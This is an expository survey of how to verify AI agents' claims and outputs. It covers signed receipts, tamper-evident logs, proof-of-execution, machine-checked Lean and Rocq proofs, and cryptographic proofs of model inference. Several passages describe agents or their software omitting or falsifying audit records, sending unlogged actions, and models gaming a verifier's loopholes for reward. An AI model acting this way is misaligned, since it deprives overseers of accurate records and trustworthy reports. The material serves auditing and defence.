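Public-key signatures solve this part of the problem. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts a separate process between the agent and its tools. The process holds the private key and signs a receipt for every call, and outsiders can check the receipt with the public key. Each receipt also records whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, so a failed transfer can't support the claim that the supplier has been paid. In a test on 60 live responses, the system caught 25 of the 26 with unsupported claims but also flagged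 13 of the 34 sound ones. Its false-alarm rate was far higher than NabaOS's on its scripted test, and blocking that many sound responses would soon annoy users.

The department still runs the process that signs, so it could sign a false receipt. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service on the other end sign instead. The bank would sign a receipt for each transfer with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. Neither the agent nor whoever runs it can forge the bank's signature. Creating a receipt takes only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, but services have no particular reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

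### Logs, and what they leave out

A receipt covers only one call, so an auditor who wants the whole history needs a log that nobody can edit undetected. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a *hash chain*, in which each row contains a sequence number, a record of what happened, the hash of the previous row, and a hash of all three. A verifier starts at the first row, recomputes every hash and reports the first mismatch. If someone lowers a payment in row 40, that row's hash no longer matches its contents. If they recompute the hash, it no longer matches the copy in row 41, and so on to the end. Someone who controls the whole file can recompute every row, so an outsider has to save a copy of the latest hash from time to time.

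Large public logs arrange the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. To show that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies one neighbouring hash per level and the verifier recomputes the root. Doubling the log adds one level, and *Right to History* (2026) cites a result that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes about 3 kilobytes. A second kind of proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. Certificate Transparency, the public record of website certificates, works this way.

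Signatures don't reveal an event that nobody logged. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this with two hypothetical histories. In the first, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the second, it also sends an unapproved email and doesn't log it. The logs are identical and all their signatures verify, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. If it certifies that every email had approval, it is wrong in the second. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because the auditor needs a record that the agent and its operators do not write. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a log with valid signatures lists three emails, but the mail gateway's record lists four.

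Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on coding agents. In 28 runs, they made the software that runs an agent falsify its own record by leaving out a reply or inventing a sentence. The record's hash chain still verified every time, but a separate ledger of the traffic between the software and the model exposed all 28 falsifications. In a later test with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted, which was that SWE-agent, a widely used program, had silently dropped tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks examined in the paper keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

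### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang try to cover a whole sequence of actions with one object, which has three parts:

- The *contract* names the person the agent acts for, the permitted actions, the policy in force and the period of validity.
- The *event stream* is a hash-linked record of signed decisions and actions.
- The *replay context* holds what an auditor needs to rerun the sequence, such as the model's version, random seeds and the data that tools returned.

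A validator checks that the execution began with an approval under a current contract, that a gateway approved each action within its scope, and that nothing followed from a refused action. It also checks the hashes and signatures and compares the events with the replay context. If all the checks pass, the gateway can sign a certificate for the sequence.

To define security, Rhodes and Kang set up a game. The adversary may take over the model, submit crafted requests and collect genuine signatures from the gateway and the recorder. It wins if the validator accepts a sequence that in reality broke one of the guarantees, for example because a payment went out without approval. They prove a bound on its chance of winning, which in simplified form is

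P(win) ≤ δ + ε_trace + ε_dep + ε_clock.

δ covers forged signatures and hash collisions, and is negligible if the cryptography holds. The other three terms depend on how well people run the system, and are the chances that an action never enters the record, that a step used an input it didn't declare, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the gateway's or the recorder's key.

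The first of these, ε_trace, matters most. If an action has a one in a thousand chance of going unrecorded, the bound can't fall below one in a thousand, however strong the signatures are. Rhodes and Kang therefore show how to design a system so that its trace is complete. Only one component, the *effector*, holds the credentials needed to make changes. Before it acts, it must send the event to the recorder and wait for a signed acknowledgement, so every change has an entry.

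In the department, this means that only the payment program has the bank login, so the agent can ask for a payment but can't make one. The argument no longer holds if an employee leaves a copy of the login in a file the agent can read. The department can look for such leaks by comparing the log with the bank's own statement. A transfer that appears only on the statement bypassed the recorder. An entry that appears only in the log is less alarming, because the program records a payment before making it and the transfer may have failed.

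In a small prototype, the checks added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. The validator rejected every tampered record over 10,000 trials of each attack, but the attacks broke the rules by construction, so the result shows only that the code works.

### Authentic but wrong

All these methods establish who supplied a piece of information and whether anyone changed it, but not whether it is true. Blockchain developers call this the *oracle problem*. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, and a smart contract is a program that runs on it. Every computer must get the same result when it runs the contract, so the contract can't look up a price on the web, where it might change between lookups. An outside service called an oracle supplies the price instead. If the price is wrong, the ledger still records it and the contract acts on it. According to *Design and Evaluation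 of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), 41 attacks that manipulated oracles cost financial protocols more than 400 million dollars in 2022. *Cool, But What About Oracles?* (2024) describes the same problem in accounting, where a blockchain cannot verify that data from a third party is true.

Asking several sources helps only if they are independent. *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (2025) lists "freeloading" among the risks, in which oracles copy one another's answers. Web pages also copy one another, so Maxwell groups near-identical pages and counts each group as one source. The method caught every copy when about 15 percent of the wording was changed and 40 percent of the groups when about 30 percent was changed. It caught none at 45 percent, and anyone with a language model can reword a rumour that much in seconds.

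Facts also go out of date. *Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) proposes signed retrieval records for systems that answer questions from documents. A manifest holds hashes of the cited sources and can carry an expiry time, and a signed receipt links the answer to its evidence. The design is sensible but untested, and its performance figures are targets. The expiry time is also a guess about how long the sources will stay accurate. For the budget, it would be safer to read the balance again immediately before paying and block other payments until the transfer is complete.

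A source may also be malicious. A tool can return a false balance and still receive a valid receipt for it, and a genuine, validly signed invoice can contain a prompt injection.

### When the supplier's key is stolen

Suppose a thief steals the supplier's signing key on 3 March, intercepts a real invoice for 1,150 euros, replaces the supplier's bank account with another one and signs the invoice again. The signature verifies, the payment and the largest possible fee fit the budget exactly, and the goods are in the warehouse. If the thief had invented an invoice, the warehouse clerk would have reported that no goods had arrived. Unless the fraud model reacts to the new account, the gate pays the thief, and the receipts and the log accurately record the payment.

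The supplier notices the theft on 10 March and revokes the key. The department must decide which signatures to reject, and it can't rely on the invoice date, because the thief can sign an invoice on 12 March and date it 1 March. Figuera has a good solution for service receipts, which would also work for invoices if suppliers published a hash of each one in a public log. The checker uses the time the log recorded the entry, which the thief can't backdate. It rejects the invoice forged on 12 March but still accepts a forgery logged on 5 March, before the revocation. The supplier could backdate the revocation to 3 March, but then the checker would also reject genuine invoices from that week.

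Revocation works only if it reaches every checker. Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer showed that the camera would sign an AI image. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues report, one of Adobe's tools still accepted the signature as valid. C2PA makes revocation checks optional, partly to protect privacy. In October 2026, browser makers blocked eight compromised keys of the certificate authority eMudhra, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Public logs let Chrome's developers search for rogue certificates, and they found none. But a program written in Go rejects the keys only after someone rebuilds the program with the update, according to the same outlet's *Go Issues Emergency Update Blocking Eight CA Keys Over Undisclosed Security Concerns* (2026).

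The department can protect itself better with a payment rule than with faster revocation. The specification can require that every payment go to the account the supplier gave when it signed the contract, and that an employee confirm any change of account by calling a number already on file. A thief who has only the key could still sign invoices, but the gate will not send money to a new account.

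## Attaching a machine-checkable proof to an output

A signature can show that the figure of 700 euros came from the accounting system, but not that the agent calculated correctly from it or that a program the agent wrote does what it is meant to do. For claims like these, the agent can send a formal proof with its output. The recipient runs a checker on the proof and doesn't have to trust the agent, but somebody still has to read the statement that the proof establishes.

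### What arrives with the answer

The compression program lean-zip, which AI agents repeatedly made faster, comes with a theorem in Lean. In ordinary notation, the version on kirancodes.me is

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and all data smaller than 1 gigabyte. A recipient reads this line and the definitions behind it, and leaves the proof to Lean's kernel, the small core that decides whether a proof is valid. Rocq works in the same way.

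With verification languages such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust programs, the programmer writes conditions into the code, for instance that a function receives a non-empty list and returns its largest element. The verifier turns these conditions into logical questions and passes them to an SMT solver. The recipient reads the conditions and runs the verifier again. Programmers have less to write than in a proof assistant because the solver fills in many steps, but the recipient has to trust a verifier and a solver that are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

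A dishonest proposer can also cheat in Lean. They can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. They can even add the theorem itself as an axiom. Comparator, a tool in Lean's package index Reservoir, guards against this. The recipient supplies a file stating the theorem to be proved, and the proposer supplies another with the solution. Comparator checks that the solution proves that theorem and uses only permitted axioms. The sample configuration permits the three axioms that Lean's mathematics library normally uses. The recipient can also have a second, separately written kernel check the proof.

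The sender of a proof does not need to understand it. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) describes spending a month directing AI models to a Lean proof of a conjecture that John Conway posed 50 years ago. It concerns omnific integers, a kind of whole number that can be infinitely large. The conjecture is that if ab = cd, then there are omnific integers e, f, g and h such that a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh. For ordinary numbers, 6 × 10 = 4 × 15 splits this way with e = 2, f = 3, g = 2 and h = 5. Abramov, a self-described "math noob", could not vouch for the argument, but offered as evidence that the proof had passed a public registry's mechanical checks and that a few people who knew both Lean and the field had read the statement and thought it correct.

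Reviewing a theorem's statement can take substantial work, even when a machine checks the proof. *libshrincs* (2026) is a cryptographic library in C, intended for Bitcoin. Language models wrote most of its security proof, which is in Rocq. Human reviewers can skip the proof, but they have to judge whether the definitions capture the intended scheme and the right assumptions, and whether the theorem gives a useful bound. Rocq's kernel would also accept a theorem with a useless bound, such as that an attacker succeeds with probability at most 1. The library's developer wrote a tutorial for reviewers who have never used Rocq.

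Proofs of this kind seem to remove the bugs they cover. In a test described on kirancodes.me, an AI agent spent a weekend feeding lean-zip unusual inputs. Over 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, but both were outside what the proofs covered, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on.

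### Proof-carrying output

Avni and colleagues designed their proof-carrying output for decisions under rules published by a named authority, such as a tax office. Each rule φ must be *decidable*, which means that some procedure always determines whether it holds. A signed input x and an output y comply with the rule exactly when φ(x, y) = 1.

Suppose the tax office charges companies 10 percent on the first 20,000 euros of profit and 30 percent on the rest. Then φ(x, y) = 1 exactly when

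y = 0.1 × min(x, 20,000) + 0.3 × max(x − 20,000, 0).

For a profit of 30,000 euros, only an output of 5,000 complies. If an AI system returns 4,500, it can't produce a valid proof. The full procedure is as follows:

1. The AI system returns its output with a formal proof.
2. The person or company that will act on the output has independent validators check that it follows from the inputs under the published rule.
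3. That person or company commits to the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time, and records the commitment on a ledger that only accepts additions.
4. Only then does it act.
5. If an auditor asks, it reveals the proof.

The third step has to come before the fourth because a company that could record its evidence after acting might look for a version of the rule that permitted what it had already done. The commitment prevents the company from later denying which output and proof it relied on, and the ledger doesn't reveal its tax affairs to everyone else.

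Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, autonomous-vehicle compliance and transparency in recommendations. They use signal temporal logic for rules about quantities that change over time. For example, a rule might require a car to slow to below 50 kilometres an hour within two seconds whenever the gap to the car ahead falls below 20 metres. A validator can determine whether a finite recording satisfies such a rule.

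If the rule is decidable, the validator could evaluate φ(x, y) itself without a proof, and for the tax formula it could do so almost instantly. A proof saves work when the evaluation is long and the proof is short, as when a solver searches millions of conditions and finds a brief contradiction. In simpler cases, the main benefit is the record, and Avni and colleagues call the ledger layer their primary security contribution.

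Avni and colleagues exclude three things from the guarantee: free-form prose, the authenticity of the inputs and the correctness of the specification. The proof doesn't cover a letter that the AI system adds to explain the calculation. It also doesn't rule out that the company understated its profit or that the formula misstates the tax law. Avni and colleagues also suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on example cases with proofs, so that companies can produce proofs more reliably.

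### Certificates for retrieved evidence

Much of what language models write is the prose that Avni and colleagues exclude. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) has a model interpret the prose and Lean check the calculations that follow. In one example, a system recommends a drug and cites documents in support. A model splits the recommendation into small claims and judges whether the documents support each one, contradict it, do both or do neither. Lean then checks that the total weight of the contradicted and contested claims stays below a limit.

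Many systems report only the share of claims that their documents support. If the documents support 19 of a recommendation's 20 equally weighted claims, that share is 95 percent, even if the remaining claim is that the patient's kidneys can tolerate the drug and the drug's official label contradicts it. With a 2 percent limit on contradicted claims, the gate would block this recommendation, because one claim in 20 is 5 percent. Alternatively, the system can deliver the largest part of the answer that passes and log the claims it dropped.

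Koomullil tested this on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions with supporting documents, after inserting contradictions. The certificates caught all the contradictions and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of sound answers. A filter that compared texts by similarity wrongly blocked 26.6 percent when set to catch them all. But Koomullil had revised the hypotheses in earlier rounds of the test, so the result needs to be replicated on new data.

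Document search can also be unstable. A retrieval system represents each text as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. If replacing a word with a synonym moves the query's embedding by 0.35, but the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only for moves of up to 0.10, the system may return different documents for the same question. One type of certificate therefore checks whether edits that change the meaning move the embedding further than edits that preserve it. They did for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short, deliberately difficult queries.

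Koomullil also derives a limit for a chain of such steps. Let mᵢ be the disturbance that step i tolerates before its decision may change, and gⱼ the most by which step j can multiply a disturbance. The whole chain then tolerates

B = minᵢ (mᵢ / ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ gⱼ).

Suppose the first step tolerates a disturbance of 0.10 and can double it, and the second step tolerates 0.12. Then B is the smaller of 0.10 and 0.12/2, which is 0.06. The second step sets the limit even though it tolerates more than the first.

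A third type of certificate covers an agent's actions and requires a proof that stated conditions hold before and after each step. In a test on a set of files, this requirement blocked 67 percent of injected unsafe actions and no harmless ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 percent. Koomullil had set a target of 95 percent in advance. The checker worked correctly on the attacks that got through, but the conditions didn't cover what made those actions unsafe.

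All the certificates that depend on language are vulnerable to misreading. If the model misreads the drug label, Lean proves a correct theorem about a wrong judgement. Koomullil writes such dependencies into Lean as named assumptions, five of which will always depend on models or people. An auditor can list the assumptions, which is better than having a single confidence score, but they may still be false.

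### Who writes the proofs

In 2025, finding proofs was still a serious obstacle. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for a program with a proof that it met each one. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this gap, but Dafny's solver also leaves less for the model to write. Later that year, in *VeruSAGE*, Yang and colleagues collected 849 unfinished proofs from eight verified Rust systems, and their best agent completed over 80 percent of them.

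In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude had written in Lean in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working towards one for years. Anthropic's technical report counts 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code. According to the report, the code, most of it machine-written, is not yet in a form suitable for Lean's mathematics library. This doesn't affect a kernel's ability to check the proof, but it matters to anyone who hopes to learn from the proof or reuse it.

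In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents translate functions from CPython into Lean and prove theorems about them. CPython runs almost all Python code and was not designed for verification. Agents first tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a function counted only after a second agent had reviewed it. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the project had covered about 16 percent of CPython. It also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. The theorems are about the translations, which have been tested against CPython but not proved equivalent to it.

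### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, avoided that gap by proving theorems about compiled machine code. They started from *fuzzing*, the usual way to look for crashes. A small test program passes bytes to a library's function, and a tool called a fuzzer runs it on millions of inputs. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for many open-source libraries. But no fuzzer can try every input. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 inputs of just 16 bytes, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

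Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using proofs in place of a fuzzer's search for inputs that cause failures. Claude proved theorems for 239 fuzz-test programs, which cover functions in 123 libraries. Each theorem states that for every input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Because the tests already existed, nobody had to translate a requirement from English. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

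The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per test program. No person could review that much, but a kernel can check the proofs instead. A proof that takes days to produce is of little use at a gate when an agent has to pay an invoice that afternoon. It makes more sense for a library that millions of programs will use for years.

A user should read the theorem closely before relying on it. It covers only the functions that the tests call, which may not be all the functions in a library. It also doesn't require a correct result, so an image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy it. Claude found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and a proof about patched code doesn't protect anyone who runs the old version. Anthropic is publishing proofs for programs that needed no changes and specifications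 for programs that Claude could not prove. The figure of 239 counts only the successes, so it is not a success rate.

The theorems also depend on a model of the machine with a RISC-V processor, a simplified Linux, a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version of the standard C library. Their compiled programs are different, so the theorems don't cover them. The proofs are still good evidence about the shared source code, because many mistakes that crash a program on one processor would crash it on another.

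A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof for a complete x86 program linked with the common C library, glibc. This is considerably harder because such a program typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as its RISC-V counterpart before it reaches its own code. The routine that compares two pieces of text takes 316 instructions in the variant glibc selected and 14 in the RISC-V version.

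Leip's theorem assumes that the processor matches the one in the developers' virtual machine, the operating system does not refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. Even then, the theorem allows a crash while glibc starts up. Leip argues that people have to check the processor model only once, after which many proofs can use it. That is a good reason to invest in the model, but an error in it would affect all those proofs.

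### Training a model to prove its answers

A checker can also help to train the proposer, because it accepts or rejects each attempt and a developer can use that result as a reward. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues set out the theory in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their *self-proving model* produces an answer and then proves to a verifier that the answer is correct, possibly over several rounds of questions.

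One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 212 and 159, the model outputs 53 and the coefficients 1 and −1. V checks that 53 divides both numbers and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor can exceed 53, and V can confirm the answer without searching for a divisor itself.

The verifier V is guaranteed to be sound on every input, whichever model supplies the answer. The guarantee for the trained model holds only on average. If users draw inputs from a given distribution D, the model gives a correct answer and convinces V with probability at least β. The model may fail to prove its answer for a particular input, and if users start asking a different kind of question, it may fail most of the time. Users would notice these failures because V would reject the answers.

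Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. It can imitate records of conversations that convinced V, or it can try to convince V itself and learn from the attempts that succeed. In their experiments, a small model that learned to calculate divisors found the right answer more often than it could prove it. Showing it intermediate steps of the calculation narrowed the gap considerably.

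This works because V tests a fixed relation between the input and the answer. If the model can choose the statement it proves, it will learn from the same reward to prove trivial ones. If V has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it, since a successful trick earns the same reward as a real proof. The developer has to set the statement and secure V before training starts.

### When a result comes "checked in Lean"

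On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers. Its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Of these papers, 290 came with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to judging such results, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog.

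Buzzard would have a reader begin with the statement and ask whether it matches the one in the paper. To show how easily it can differ, he gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed and would reject only an attempt to prove it.

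A missing proof can reveal a mistake in a formal statement, but a statement that is merely too weak can still be proved, so the mistake goes unnoticed by the proof checker. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalizations, about 13 percent, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might easily have assumed it did.

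Sometimes even an expert can't tell what a theorem means by reading a few lines. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. He considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a random mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

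A machine-checked proof doesn't necessarily verify the written argument published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't follow the proof in the accompanying text. If the Lean statement faithfully expresses the theorem, the theorem still holds, but readers can't rely on Lean to have checked the written argument.

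Buzzard's next test is to compile the code. When Anthropic asked him to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the 13 million lines in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof compiled on that machine. Most readers don't have one like it and will have to trust someone else's report that the proof compiled. Even when a proof compiles, a reader needs to know which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel accepts it in case the first has a bug. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet run all the tests that Buzzard recommends, although he saw no reason to expect them to fail.

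## Proving a computation with succinct cryptographic proofs

Lean's kernel has to check every step of a formal proof, which is why Buzzard needed such a large machine. The checker of a succinct proof reads a much shorter file and does some arithmetic, with a tiny chance of error that anyone can calculate in advance. Some succinct proofs are also *zero-knowledge*, which means they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement. With such a proof, the department could show its bank that a payment fits the budget without revealing the budget, and the firm that runs the fraud model could prove where a score came from without revealing the model.

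The prover turns the claim into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x − 1. The checker then tests these equations at a random point.

### Turning a rule into equations

Cryptographers call the translation into equations *arithmetization*. Gabbay gives a compact version in which every statement becomes a number that is zero if the statement is true and positive if it is false. An equality becomes the square of the difference between its two sides. If the department has spent 700 euros and pays 1,200, a claimed total of 1,900 gives

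(700 + 1,200 − 1,900)² = 0,

while a false total of 1,800 gives 100² = 10,000.

"And" becomes a sum. Squares are never negative, so the sum is zero only if every term is zero. "Or" becomes a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. Suppose the supplier has two registered accounts, ending in 41 and 58. A payment to the account ending in 58 gives (58 − 41)² × (58 − 58)² = 0, and a payment to one ending in 60 gives 19² × 2² = 1,444.

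A calculation with several steps has to include every step its answer depends on. In one of Gabbay's examples, a table lists powers of 2, and each entry has to point to the entry it builds on. The entry for 2² = 4 points to 2¹ = 2, which points to 2⁰ = 1. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails because the entry for 2¹ is missing, even though 2² = 4 is true.

Most proof systems calculate modulo a large prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. These remainders form a *finite field*, where Gabbay's rule for "and" can fail because errors can cancel out. Modulo 5, for instance, 1² + 2² = 0. Gabbay's argument holds for ordinary integers and fractions, so one suggested remedy is a proof system that works with integers. Another remedy is to weight the errors randomly. If two claims have errors e₁ and e₂, and at least one of these is not zero, then e₁ + ηe₂ = 0 for at most one value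 of η. A checker that picks η at random therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/p. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) uses this bound in its protocol for language models.

The budget is an inequality, which takes a little more work to prove. A common method is to write the unspent amount in binary. The payment leaves 100 of the 2,000 euros, and 100 = 64 + 32 + 4. The prover supplies eleven binary digits, shows that each digit b is 0 or 1 with the equation b(b − 1) = 0, and shows that together they make 100. If the bank's 150-euro fee counts too, the unspent amount is −50. Modulo a prime of about two billion, −50 equals a number just below two billion, which is too large to write in eleven binary digits. *Sable*, which proves the output of language models modulo the prime 2,130,706,433, sets limits of this kind on every equation. Without them, a prover could change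 a result by a multiple of the prime and still pass the check.

### Testing one random point

Suppose the department wants to prove that its whole ledger adds up. Two rows are enough to show the method.

| Row | Spent before | Payment | Spent after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 1,200 | 1,900 |

For each column, the prover finds a polynomial that equals the row 1 value at x = 1 and the row 2 value at x = 2. The three polynomials are A(x) = 200x + 300, B(x) = 1,000x − 800 and C(x) = 1,200x − 500. The ledger is correct, so A(x) + B(x) = C(x) for every x, including values that correspond to no row.

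Now suppose the prover changes the last figure to 1,800. C(x) becomes 1,100x − 400, and

A(x) + B(x) − C(x) = 100x − 100.

This is zero only at x = 1, because row 1 is still correct. At x = 10 it is 900. A single false entry therefore makes the expression nonzero at almost every point, so the checker can detect the error without looking at the row that contains it.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points. If the checker picks a point at random from a field F with |F| elements, a false equation passes with probability at most d/|F|. A ledger with a million rows gives polynomials of degree just under a million. With *Sable*'s prime, the bound is about 1 in 2,100, which is far too high. To lower it, *Sable* draws most of its random points from a larger field with about 2^124 elements, while keeping its data in the small field, where arithmetic is fast. For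 the ledger, this would lower the bound to about 5 in 10^32.

The bound has to be this low because a dishonest prover can usually try again. Most systems have no live checker to pick the random point, so the prover hashes everything it has written so far and uses the result as the point. This method, known as the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later, but it also lets a prover alter its data and hash again until it gets a point that lets a false claim pass. If each attempt had a 1 in 2,100 chance of success, a computer would succeed almost immediately. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows for 2^64 such attempts when calculating the error of a related system.

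### Why the prover commits first

The checker doesn't have the ledger, so it has to ask the prover for A(10), B(10) and C(10). A dishonest prover could answer with any three numbers that add up. The prover therefore has to commit to the polynomials before it learns the point, and then show that each answer matches its commitment. Cryptographers call this last step *opening* the commitment.

*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a widely used scheme for this, called KZG after its inventors. It relies on the fact from school algebra that f(z) = y exactly when X − z divides f(X) − y without a remainder. The correct C has the value 11,500 at 10, and 1,200X − 500 − 11,500 = 1,200(X − 10), so the division leaves no remainder. If the prover gave the value as 11,400, the remainder would be 100. KZG lets the checker test the division using only the commitment, a single short value however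 long the polynomial is.

Setting up KZG requires a secret number, and anyone who keeps a copy can forge openings, so the setup becomes part of the trusted base. Other schemes put the data in a Merkle tree. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that these schemes need no elliptic curves and may resist quantum computers. Proofs in these schemes tend to be much larger.

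Every proof of a fraud score must also open the firm's commitment to its model, and repeated openings can leak information. *Sable* is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a secret model's parameters, so it suits models that are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, masks its openings with random values, but one commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

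### Proving a matrix product

A language model calculates its output in layers, and most of the work in each layer is matrix multiplication. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. For example, inputs 2, 3, 1 and 4 with weights 5, 1, 2 and 3 give 10 + 3 + 2 + 12 = 27. A real entry may have thousands of terms, and the *sumcheck protocol* lets a checker confirm their sum without adding them up.

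The protocol labels the four terms with two binary digits, so that h(0,0) = 10, h(0,1) = 3, h(1,0) = 2 and h(1,1) = 12. The polynomial h(x, y) = 10 − 8x − 7y + 17xy takes these values. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 27 and sends q₁(x) = h(x,0) + h(x,1) = 13 + x.
2. The checker confirms that q₁(0) + q₁(1) = 13 + 14 = 27 and picks a random number, say 5. The prover now has to show that h(5,0) + h(5,1) = q₁(5) = 18.
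3. The prover sends q₂(y) = h(5, y) = 78y − 30.
4. The checker confirms that q₂(0) + q₂(1) = −30 + 48 = 18 and picks another random number, say 2, which gives q₂(2) = 126.
5. The checker uses the commitments to confirm that h(5,2) = 126.

Suppose the prover claims 28 instead. It can't send 13 + x, which adds up to 27, so it might send the constant 14. At x = 5 this gives 14, but the true value is 18. The prover must now defend this new false claim, and at the end it has to match a value it committed to before the protocol began. It avoids this only if the checker happens to pick a point where the false polynomial agrees with the true one, which here is x = 1.

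In a real proof, the prover commits to the inputs and weights separately and sends quadratic polynomials. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 32,768 terms takes 15 rounds. With random points from a field of 2^124 elements, the chance of error is at most 30/2^124, or about 1 in 10^36.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how a prover extends this to a whole network. The prover starts with the output and uses sumcheck to turn a claim about one layer into two claims about the layer before. The checker merges the two with a random weight, and the process repeats until only claims about the input and the model's parameters remain, which the checker verifies using the commitments.

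### Tables for the other steps

Between the matrix products, a network applies functions that are inefficient to write as polynomials, such as exponentials and square roots. Designers instead list the permitted input-output pairs in a table, and a *lookup argument* proves that every pair the prover used is in the table. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries. The tabulated values for GELU, a function common in language models, were off by 0.026 percent on average.

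Lookup counts can wrap around too. The method in *Sable* compares how often each pair occurs in the calculation and in the table, but it counts modulo p, a prime of about two billion. A proof for a text of 16,384 tokens (word pieces) needs about 700 billion lookups, so a prover could use a forged pair exactly p times and its count would be zero. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and checks each group separately.

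### The proof covers an integer model

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, so the same model can give slightly different results when the server handles a different number of requests at once. If a small difference changes one token, every later token may change too. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, so designers convert the model to integers and prove that version's computation.

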